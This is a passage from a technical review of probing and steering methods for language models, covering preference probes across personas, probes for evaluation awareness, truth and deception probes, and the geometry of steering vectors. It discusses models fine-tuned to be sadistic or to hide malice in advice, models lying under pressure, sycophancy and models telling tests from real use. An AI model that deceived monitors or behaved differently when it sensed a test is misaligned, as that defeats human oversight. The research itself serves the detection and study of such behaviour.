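Prompts change a persona only mildly, because the model's weights stay the same. For a stronger test, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. They used 1,485 examples, about half of them sadistic responses and half bad medical or financial advice of a kind known to cause broad misalignment. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and scored within about one percentage point of the original on two capability tests. Its preferences across topics also reversed, with harmful requests near the top and mathematics at the bottom.

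The probes barely transferred between the Assistant and the sadist. On 1,207 tasks, the Assistant probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist probe's predictions correlated with the Assistant's at 0.05. The sadist probe worked reasonably well on the sadist's own held-out choices, reaching 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the Assistant probe on the Assistant's. The poor transfer was therefore not caused by a lack of linearly readable preferences in the fine-tuned model.

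These results don't establish that prompts reuse a preference direction while fine-tuning creates a new one, because the grid of prompted personas came from Gemma and the fine-tuned sadist from Qwen. The sadist probe also used activations recorded with a sadistic persona prompt in place, so the test combined fine-tuning with prompting. The missing comparison is an unmodified Qwen prompted to play the sadist.

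Results from Llama-3.1-8B show that a probe can still transfer to a persona created by changing the model's weights rather than its prompt. The researchers tested a version that other developers had fine-tuned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities correlated with those of the default model at −0.14, yet a probe trained on the default model predicted them with a correlation of 0.25. The second figure again favours the probe, because the researchers chose the best layer for each persona. They also suggest that a smaller model may compress the preferences of several personas into a shared space, while a larger one keeps them apart.

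The paper's claims also became narrower. In the abstract on the conference website, Gilg and colleagues describe the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the conclusion of a later version, they write that "some preference information" transfers across prompted personas and that weight-level transfer has limits. The later claim fits the evidence better, because an average correlation of 0.44 and a clear bias towards the training persona suggest partial sharing.

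### Mistaking the format of a test for a test

The performance of probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, also varies with the training set. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built six mean-difference probes for Llama-3.3-70B from five datasets, using one dataset in two ways. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 on a benchmark of prompts from tests and real use. The best probe had an advantage because it was trained on other questions from that benchmark.

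A high score is weak evidence that any of the six directions is specific to testing. A probe built from 203 direct questions about whether the model was undergoing an evaluation scored 0.816, but one built from questions about whether ordinary factual statements were true, which had nothing to do with testing, scored 0.795. Both scored much higher than prompt length (0.584), so they detect more than length. Nguyen and colleagues did not report cosines between their probes, so the vectors may be similar or quite different.

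The probe built from direct questions sometimes classified real requests as tests when they looked like benchmark mathematics problems. Devbunova (2026) designed an experiment around this confusion in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The usual training set compares benchmark questions, which have a rigid format, with informal messages from users. Format and purpose are perfectly correlated in this set, as in the bottom row of the table of tilts, so a probe could use either one to tell the classes apart.

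Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length. The probe classified 94.5% of user messages as tests after another model rewrote them as benchmark-style questions, but almost none when that model gave them an academic tone without changing their format. It also missed every test prompt written as casual conversation.

A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts. This is strong evidence that the first probe had learned format, but weaker evidence that the second learned purpose, because a probe that recognised the sources of the prompts could also have got these results. All the user messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection and all the test prompts from others, and the held-out prompts came from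 the same collections as the training prompts. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only proxies, including the dialogues that stood in for conversational tests.

### Truth probes that learn the wording

A feature that indicates truth in a truth probe's training set can indicate falsehood in its test set. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on other datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that uses only the words, without activations or knowledge of the world.

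When this classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another, its accuracy on statements that one number is smaller than another was 0.00. It had presumably learned that large numbers tend to come first in true statements, and the new dataset reverses that pattern. The activation probes also did poorly, with an accuracy of 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

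When the larger-than and smaller-than datasets are combined, the order of the numbers no longer predicts whether a statement is true, because it has opposite meanings in the two datasets. Probes trained on the combined data reached 0.97 on translations between Spanish and English in each model, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49. The second dataset contained no Spanish and was as narrow as the first, but adding it removed the misleading correlation between number order and truth.

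The same training data can also give different results at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on affirmative factual statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near zero. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A plausible explanation is that early layers represent whether the words in a statement belong together, and later layers compute how negation changes the statement's truth. Researchers who measured accuracy only on affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer the later layers.

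The make-up of the training set may affect the direction less in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for statements in general were more consistent in more capable models. This may not hold for preferences, where the results for Gemma and Qwen may point to the opposite trend for personas.

### What differs between the classes

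Work on deception suggests that the instructions in a training set affect a probe's performance much more than the facts do. Researchers often show the model a factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and train a probe to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, sets of facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

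Both classes contain the same facts and differ only in their instructions, so features of the facts cancel out and the probe learns whatever distinguishes the classes' instructions. On a dataset in which models lie under pressure, a probe trained with the usual instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. One trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697, although the researchers picked the best probe after seeing its results.

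The percentages also depend on how widely Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions and the facts. Their instructions covered many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and included non-deceptive controls, while the sets of facts were all fairly simple. More varied facts and less varied instructions would have produced a different split. They measured the probes' performance but not how far the weight vectors moved.

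A probe can also learn a feature that stays constant across topics. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about geography on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the probe also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in history and science. Probes trained on either of those subjects transferred equally well. But the lies on all three subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template instead of dishonesty. Leaving out one topic at a time in the preference study has a similar limit, since all the choices came from the same kind of prompt.

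### Does a broad mixture solve the problem?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model gave a false answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on these sycophantic answers did not transfer well to the five kinds of statement. However, a single probe trained on all five kinds and the sycophantic answers performed well across them.

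Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A probe trained on six of the sets performed much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They conclude that mixing tasks in the training set does not overcome this poor transfer to new tasks.

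The key difference is whether the training mixture included the kind of data used for the test. Ying and colleagues included it, so they showed that a single direction works across all their datasets. Azizian and colleagues tested on tasks they had left out, and their result shows that training on other tasks may not find such a direction. When they trained on all seven sets together, they too found a probe that was only slightly worse than the specialised ones. The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong, because cosines of 0.3 or 0.4 are far from zero for vectors with 3,584 coordinates, but their probes do lose accuracy on new tasks.

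Preference probes have generalised beyond their training data in some respects. The correlation of 0.834 on Gemma was measured on topics outside the training set, and the 0.71 for four personas was measured on personas outside it. But a probe trained on other data failed on the fine-tuned sadist. Training a probe on both the Assistant and the sadist could show whether one direction works for both, but the published results do not include such a probe.

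### Designing a better training set

Including equal numbers of tasks from each topic is not enough to separate topic from utility. In a pool of 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 harmful requests, the two are still strongly correlated if the model likes one kind of task and dislikes the other. Researchers can weaken this correlation by selecting tasks so that each topic has a similar range of utilities. They can also subtract each topic's average from both the activations and the utilities before fitting, so that the probe learns only from differences within topics. This subtraction also removes any genuine preference for one topic over another, so it is more useful as a check on the original probe than as a replacement for it.

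Matched pairs control more features at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a request for help and once as a test, with similar style, length and topic. The drawback is the small training set, since a direction based on 16 pairs may contain a lot of noise. Another method is to match the negative examples to the positive ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) paired sentences in which a model remarks that it may be facing a test with sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that contained no such remark.

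That study also shows that a mixed training set can still consist mostly of one kind of example. Remarks about the intent behind an evaluation contributed 156 training examples, and remarks about a prompt looking like a test question contributed 1,450. The second kind makes up about 90% of the combined set, so a probe fitted to that set will mostly reflect it unless the researchers weight the examples.

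For preferences, changing the context is probably more effective than adding more tasks of the same sort. The same mathematics problem can have a high utility for one persona and a low one for another, which separates its subject from its value. No selection of tasks for a single persona can separate them in this way. The personas should disagree, and at least one very different persona should be held out of training as a test. Varying the wording and format of the choice prompt would address the problem that *Rift* encountered.

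Refitting the probe without each source in turn takes little compute and shows what the direction still depends on. The test is most informative when researchers also refit after removing the same number of random tasks, and report results separately for old and new utilities. They should also steer with each refitted vector. If the vector fitted without Alpaca, which is 45 degrees from the original, shifts Gemma's choices just as strongly, the difference between the two matters little for control. A weaker effect would mean that steering depends on something the Alpaca tasks contributed.

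## Is there one direction for a behaviour, or many?

Even a single set of tasks and utilities can yield several directions that predict preference. To look for them on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues used iterated projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) as a way of removing protected attributes, such as gender, from vectors that represent text. The procedure has four steps:

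1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's weight vector, so that the probe now gives every task the same score.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until new probes no longer predict the label.

Ridge regression gives no weight to a direction along which the activations no longer vary, so the second direction is always perpendicular to the first in the coordinates used for fitting. This right angle results from the method and is not evidence that the model stores preference in two separate places.

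### Why the rounds do not count dimensions

Ravfogel and colleagues remove directions over repeated rounds because one round usually leaves part of the attribute behind. Several directions can each capture some of the attribute, but the number of rounds needed depends heavily on which direction researchers remove.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is exactly the task's utility, u, and the second is 0.8u + 0.6e, where u and e are unrelated and each have variance 1. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, the first probe has weights (1, 0) and predicts u perfectly. Removing that direction leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so a second probe still predicts u with a correlation of 0.8, and the procedure has found two directions for a single quantity.

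One removal is enough if researchers instead remove the direction given by each coordinate's covariance with u. Here the covariances are 1 and 0.8. Removing the direction (1, 0.8) leaves only the position along (0.8, −1), which is 0.8u − (0.8u + 0.6e) = −0.6e and does not depend on u. In any number of dimensions, this removal leaves nothing that correlates with u, so no linear probe can predict u on the data used to compute the covariances.

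For a label with two values, the covariance vector points along the difference between the two class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared removing this one direction with 35 rounds of iterated projection for gender in word vectors. Both were about equally good at preventing linear classifiers from recovering gender. Most effects of the 35 rounds appeared after the classifiers had failed, so the later rounds were probably removing something other than gender. The single removal changed the similarities between unrelated words less, though iterated projection scored better on one test of bias.

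In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out how to remove all the linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. If researchers know each task's utility, the solution is to subtract whatever the utility predicts about the activation:

x′ = x − (u − ū) · Cov(x, u) / Var(u)

Here ū is the average utility. Every activation moves along the same vector, Cov(x, u), by an amount that depends only on its task's utility. This removes only linear information. *MANCE* (2026) explains that, for labels with two values, the classes can still differ in how widely their activations spread along some axis, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference.

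For one set of utilities, removing a single direction can always eliminate the linear information, however many rounds iterated projection takes. The number of rounds also depends on the ridge penalty α. A larger α brings the ridge direction closer to the covariance vector, so removing the ridge direction leaves less linear information for the next probe. Counting dimensions is more meaningful when the directions must work on new topics, or when there are several sets of utilities to predict, such as those of different personas.

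### What remains on Gemma after the first removal

Gilg and colleagues applied iterated projection to Gemma's activations at layer 32. After removing each direction, they measured how well a new probe predicted utilities on held-out tasks from the same sources and on topics left out of training. The correlation barely fell on the same sources as they removed more directions, but it collapsed on the left-out topics after the first removal.

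For the second measure, they left out each of 13 topics in turn and averaged the 13 correlations. This is stricter than the pooled correlation of 0.834 reported earlier, because correctly predicting a topic's overall level doesn't raise the average.

Comparing the two measures separates a general signal from topic-specific ones. If Gemma preferred long requests in coding and requests with a named genre in fiction, a probe could combine many such cues and predict utilities well on new tasks from the same topics. But none of the cues would help with a topic outside the training set. The later directions behaved this way, and Gilg and colleagues conclude that they encode topic-specific confounds.

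The collapse doesn't rule out a weaker general signal in the remaining activations. A probe trained on familiar topics may give such a signal little weight if strong topic cues predict the same utilities better. The first two probes must also overlap in what they detect, because two probes this accurate produce correlated scores even when their weight vectors are perpendicular.

Gilg and colleagues also applied the first three directions to activations recorded under 20 persona prompts and compared the scores with each persona's own utilities. The median correlation was 0.58 for the first direction and 0.55 for the second. The third direction's correlation averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive or intrinsic values, but only about 0.16 for prompts that explicitly inverted the usual preferences.

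The second direction fails on new topics but works for new personas, probably because the new personas were tested on familiar kinds of task, where topic cues could still help. The third direction fits this explanation especially well, because a probe that detected only fixed features of a task would predict well for a persona with roughly the Assistant's tastes and badly for one with the opposite tastes. The second direction may also rely partly on such features, since a median over 20 prompts can hide poor results on the few that reverse the Assistant's preferences.

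Gilg and colleagues infer that the preference shifts caused by personas occupy at least two dimensions. The two correlations do not establish this, because two perpendicular directions both predicted a single utility in the earlier example. The evidence would be better if the two scores together predicted a persona's utilities more accurately than any single direction could, but the published comparison tests each direction separately.

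They say that the preference vector is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, and they explicitly do not say that it is the only one. The iterated projection results support that position. Only the first direction found this way generalises across topics, which is a good reason to single it out even though others also carry information about preference.

### How the direction changes from layer to layer

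Each layer has its own probe, so there are many candidate directions even without iterated projection. Gilg and colleagues trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma and computed the cosine between every pair. The probes from layers 2 to 17 form one loosely aligned group, and those from layers 29 to 59 form another. Within the late group, every pair has a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbouring layers have cosines of 0.8 or more. Early and late probes are almost perpendicular. The pattern is the same at the end-of-turn token and at the token that names the assistant.

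They also applied each probe to activations from every other layer. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at one layer predicted utilities well at any other layer in that range. Early probes worked poorly on late activations, and vice versa.

The researchers describe the preference vector as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. The transfer results support this for the later layers, which make up slightly more than half the network. The cosines are weaker evidence. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. Some agreement between neighbouring layers is also inevitable, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The probes presumably share noise as well, since an unusual utility in the training set would affect the fit at every layer. Training the probes for different layers on separate sets of tasks would remove this shared noise.

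The early probes probably use different information from the late ones. At layer 2, the model has hardly begun to combine the words of a task, so a probe there may depend on vocabulary or topic, both of which predict preference reasonably well. Measuring the accuracy of each layer's probe on held-out topics would test this. If the early directions are mostly topic cues, their accuracy should fall much more than that of the late ones.

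### The argument that steering vectors are not unique

Another argument for multiple directions is that different vectors can have the same effect on the model's outputs. Suppose a layer has three coordinates and the rest of the model uses only the first. Steering with (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 5, 0), although the two vectors are about 79 degrees apart. An experiment that measures only the outputs therefore cannot determine which vector is the right one.

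Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h at one layer. For small α, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The Jacobian J lists how much each output changes per unit change in each coordinate of h. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ or v gives the same outputs. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when its value cannot be determined from the observations.

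The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The relevant functions are differentiable almost everywhere, so that the linear approximation is available.
- The prompts are varied enough for different degrees of a trait, such as formality, to produce distinguishable activations.
- J has a rank of at least one, which means that steering can affect the outputs.

None of these guarantees that a suitable v₀ exists. One exists only if the rank of J is lower than the number of coordinates in h. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that a typical model has about 4,000 coordinates and 50,000 possible tokens, so J could have full rank, in which case every direction would have some effect on the outputs. They expect the effective rank to be much lower, with many directions having only a tiny effect. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and two vectors that differ along such a direction would be only nearly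 equivalent.

The proof also treats J as the same for every prompt. In a real model, J depends on the activation, so a direction may affect the output on one prompt but not on another. The definition of equivalence requires identical outputs on all prompts, so v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt's J. The more varied the prompts, the fewer such vectors are likely to exist, and there may be none. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate at higher steering strengths, and researchers usually need a substantial strength to change behaviour visibly.

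### The perturbation experiments

To test the theorem in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards formality, politeness and humour. They computed each steering vector as a mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts, then made an altered version by adding a random perpendicular component. To compare the two versions, they generated text with each on 100 new prompts, with 10 samples per prompt, and scored it for the trait automatically, based on marker words and style.

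The two vectors gave nearly the same scores. With ten random components per trait, the difference averaged 0.08 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that perpendicular perturbations retain 95–100% of the original steering effect.

This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the results table, it refers to steering with the perpendicular component alone. The theorem predicts that a component the model ignores should have no effect when used alone, which is the opposite of this result. If a random direction makes text as formal as the formality vector does, the most likely explanation is that the score could not detect the formality vector's effect.

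Venkatesh and Kurapath's results show signs of such a problem. They attribute values above 100% to scores near the top of the scale. In a separate test on Qwen, they report that the two vectors' formality scores differed by less than 0.022, or under 2.5%. This suggests that scores were around 0.9 out of 1 where the gap was largest, which leaves little room for steering to raise them.

The comparison between the original and altered vectors has another weakness. The researchers say they kept the altered vector about as long as the original, but adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer. A component half as long as the original adds 12% to the length. If the lengths were close, the added component was small, so similar outputs are unsurprising.

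The result does not hold for Gemma's choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues found that steering with a random direction of the same size as the preference vector did not change which task Gemma chose. An arbitrary direction therefore cannot replace the preference vector, although the vector could still contain a large component that does not affect the choice.

### Extra assumptions that could restore uniqueness

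A published abstract titled *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives the same 95–100% figure and names four kinds of structure that could make a steering vector identifiable. The first is statistical independence between the underlying traits, which would let researchers separate them. The others are sparsity (the vector involves only a few components), validation in several environments, and consistency across layers.

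Each of these conditions chooses among vectors that would otherwise be equivalent, and it finds the right one only if its assumption is true. Independence is doubtful for traits such as formality and politeness, which often occur together. Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, because a vector with one nonzero coordinate usually has many after a rotation. Testing in several environments is the most straightforward of the four, since a component that has no effect on one set of prompts may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave a full experimental comparison of these conditions to future work, and warn that each has a drawback, such as the extra data that multiple environments require.

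### What the argument means for a probe

The non-identifiability argument concerns vectors judged by their effect on outputs. Ridge regression instead selects a vector by how well its scores match the utilities. Adding a component to the probe's weights changes the scores whenever the activations vary along that component, even if it has no effect on any later layer. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0) steer identically, but as probes they give different scores to activations that differ in the second coordinate.

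The activations, utilities and penalty together determine exactly one preference vector, so the theorem does not make it ambiguous. But when there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the vector is unique partly because of the penalty, which the researchers chose and which need not match how Gemma's computation works.

The argument does apply when researchers steer with the probe's weights and treat success as confirmation that they have found the model's own direction. Part of the weight vector may help to predict utilities but have no effect when added to the activations, and researchers cannot tell from successful steering how large that part is. This is one reason two probes with a cosine similarity of 0.7 might steer equally well.

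Several perpendicular steering vectors for one behaviour can all work through a single underlying direction. If a choice depends only on movement along (1, 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both influence it, because each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). In thousands of dimensions, a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the one direction that matters. Each would have the same effect as a vector along that direction if it were ten times as long, provided the linear approximation still held.

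Researchers could test this on Gemma using the directions found by iterated projection. Gilg and colleagues report how well the second direction predicts preferences, but not whether steering with it changes them. Researchers could steer with each of the first two directions separately and record how the activations change at a later layer. If both directions shifted Gemma's choices and produced similar changes at that layer, they would probably be working through a shared component. Different changes would suggest that Gemma has more than one route from preference to choice.

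## Is the direction that predicts best also the one that changes behaviour most?

Fitting a probe tends to put weight on any coordinate that makes its score more accurate, even one whose average is the same for every label. Steering with the probe's weights moves that coordinate too, so the best direction for prediction may be a poor one for steering.

### A coordinate that only cancels noise

Suppose the mean activations of two classes, such as true and false statements, differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the within-class covariance matrix Σ_W has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere.

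The first coordinate contains a signal and some noise. The second contains mostly the same noise and no signal, so subtracting it from the first removes much of the noise. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the most accurate weights are those of the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ ∝ (1, −0.9)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so only the direction matters. With these weights, the gap between the classes is still 1, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.19. The AUROC rises from 0.76 for the first coordinate alone to 0.95.

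Suppose the rest of the model uses only the first coordinate. Adding a unit vector along the probe's weights changes the first coordinate by 0.74 and the second by −0.67, while a unit vector along the mean difference changes the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The probe's weights give a weaker push because almost half of their squared length lies along the second coordinate, in which the classes do not differ. Since the two coordinates normally rise and fall together, moving them in opposite directions may also produce activations that the model rarely encounters.

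The result is different if a later layer computes the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second. A step of length one along the probe's weights then raises that quantity by 1.35, while a step of the same length along the mean difference raises it by only 1. Which direction changes behaviour more depends on how later layers use the activations, so researchers have to test it by steering.

### The activation pattern

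Stefan Haufe and colleagues discussed the same issue in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. They distinguished the weights of a linear model from its activation pattern, which is

a = Σw

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations from all classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so the pattern describes how activations typically change as the score rises.

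In the example with two classes of equal size, pooling them adds 0.25 to the variance of the first coordinate. Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −0.9) gives 1.25 − 0.81 = 0.44 for the first coordinate and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the second. The resulting pattern, (0.44, 0), has the same direction as the mean difference, as it does for the Fisher discriminant in general. For a numerical target such as utility, the pattern of a least-squares probe is the covariance between the activations and the target.

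A ridge probe's pattern differs slightly from that covariance. Along each direction given by the singular value decomposition, it keeps the fraction s²/(s² + α) of the covariance, so it understates the covariance most along directions in which activations vary little.

### How the penalty turns the weights towards the mean difference

Ridge regression can produce weights close to either end of this comparison. Let the labels be 0 and 1, let π be the share of examples labelled 1, and let λ again be the penalty per example, α/n. Dividing the ridge equation by n gives

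(Σ + λI)w = Cov(x, y)

With two classes, the covariance on the right is π(1 − π)Δμ. The matrix Σ is the sum of the within-class covariance and a term for the gap between the classes, π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Substituting both and moving the second term to the right gives

(Σ_W + λI)w = π(1 − π)(1 − Δμᵀw)Δμ

Everything in front of the last Δμ is a single positive number, which affects the length of w but not its direction. The direction is therefore

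w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is very small, w is the Fisher discriminant direction, if Σ_W has an inverse. When λ is very large, λI outweighs Σ_W and w points along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, w is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9).

| Penalty per example (λ) | Angle to the mean difference | AUROC | Movement of the first coordinate per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42° | 0.95 | 0.74 |
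| 1 | 24° | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5° | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Very large | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The derivation also works for a numerical target such as utility. The covariance of activations and utility, Cov(x, u), replaces the mean difference, and Σ_W becomes the covariance of the activations after removing the part that utility predicts linearly. A larger penalty then turns the weights towards Cov(x, u).

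Standardising the coordinates changes the direction at the end of the path. With a very large penalty, each standardised weight is proportional to the coordinate's covariance with the target, divided by the coordinate's standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides by that standard deviation again, so each weight is proportional to the covariance divided by the coordinate's variance. The resulting direction can be very different from that of the covariances alone.

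In the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, if the classes differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, the probe's direction in the original coordinates is about 84 degrees from the direction of the covariance. Researchers who want a steering vector from a heavily penalised probe of this kind should therefore multiply the standardised weights by the standard deviations, which recovers the covariance direction.

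### The gap in real models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle between weights and patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the models work through questions from 25 reasoning tasks using chain-of-thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. They then copied activations from this reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. For each task, they fitted a penalised logistic probe to these labels at three layers of each model, for a total of 150 probes.

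The median cosine between the activation pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The algebra implies close agreement, so this figure mainly confirms that the relationship still holds approximately for penalised logistic probes. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the activations before fitting, and dividing by the standard deviations probably accounts for part of the difference between weights and pattern.

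The weights were also less stable than the pattern or the mean difference. Each probe had five versions, each trained without a different fifth of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen for the weights, but 0.99 for the pattern and for the mean difference. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so weights from separate sets of questions would be less similar. This fits *RAPTOR*, which found the mean difference more stable than a tuned probe but less accurate.

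Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from average activations. For each question, they subtracted half the average failed activation from the average recovering one, then rotated a single activation towards the result before the model answered. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% on Llama and from 52% to 86% on Qwen. This is weak evidence for a general direction of correct reasoning, because they had identified the recovering activations by checking which ones produced the right answer to that same question.

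Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46% on Llama and 50% on Qwen. A single probe per task still separated recovering activations from failed ones, with an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen. A probe can therefore predict a label across a whole task even when an averaged steering vector does not improve the answers.

### Prediction and steering along the same path

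Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared prediction and steering directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In earlier studies they cite, the mean difference steered better than a trained probe, but only those two directions were compared. Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole path between them, using the formula (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ. They caution that their results concern this formula rather than trained probes in general. Ridge regression on two classes gives the same directions, as derived above, so the results also apply to ridge probes of that kind.

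They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used true and false answers to the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. For each model and concept, they computed 13 directions, each with a different value of λ, and added the mean difference as a fourteenth. Because activations are far larger in some models than in others, they expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

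They measured prediction by the AUROC on held-out texts, using the activation at the last token. To measure steering for truthfulness, they computed how much more likely the model was to give the true answer than the most likely false one, and how far steering changed that margin. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

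Steering harder along a direction usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so comparing directions at arbitrary strengths would be unfair. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared them at strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Matching the strengths this way equalises the average side effect on neutral text, though not necessarily on the prompts used to measure truthfulness or sentiment.

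The next table gives the values of λ that predicted and steered best, including any within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The probe and the steering experiment used somewhat different texts in the main runs and matching texts in the control runs.

| Concept and model | Best λ for prediction | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ, main runs | Effect at τ, matched texts |
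|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On Gemma, the mean difference was almost useless as a probe, separating true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.596, but adding it still moved the model towards true answers.

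Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of fourteen to save time. Directions at the mean-difference end of the range steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no useful effect. The ranges of good directions for prediction and steering overlapped in only five combinations, including this exception. The 60 results are far from independent, because they come from the same three models and two datasets, but they do rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the explanation.

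A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If a model responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference, a direction's effect is its cosine with the mean difference times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. Directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit allowed them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the mean difference, too little to make up for the poor alignment. For truthfulness on Qwen, the calculation predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect at τ, 79% at 10τ and 111% at 100τ. The measured values were 25%, 80% and 112%.

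The calculation was less accurate for Gemma, where it underestimated the effect of nearly every direction. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to the mean difference, which in Gemma also has a large component that neither predicts behaviour nor changes it. Such a component lowers the cosine between the mean difference and the more useful directions.

### Where the best steering direction lies

The evidence that larger values of λ work better for steering is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference at the main layer. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect on held-out reviews than the mean difference did. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, this advantage disappeared on Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% on Qwen.

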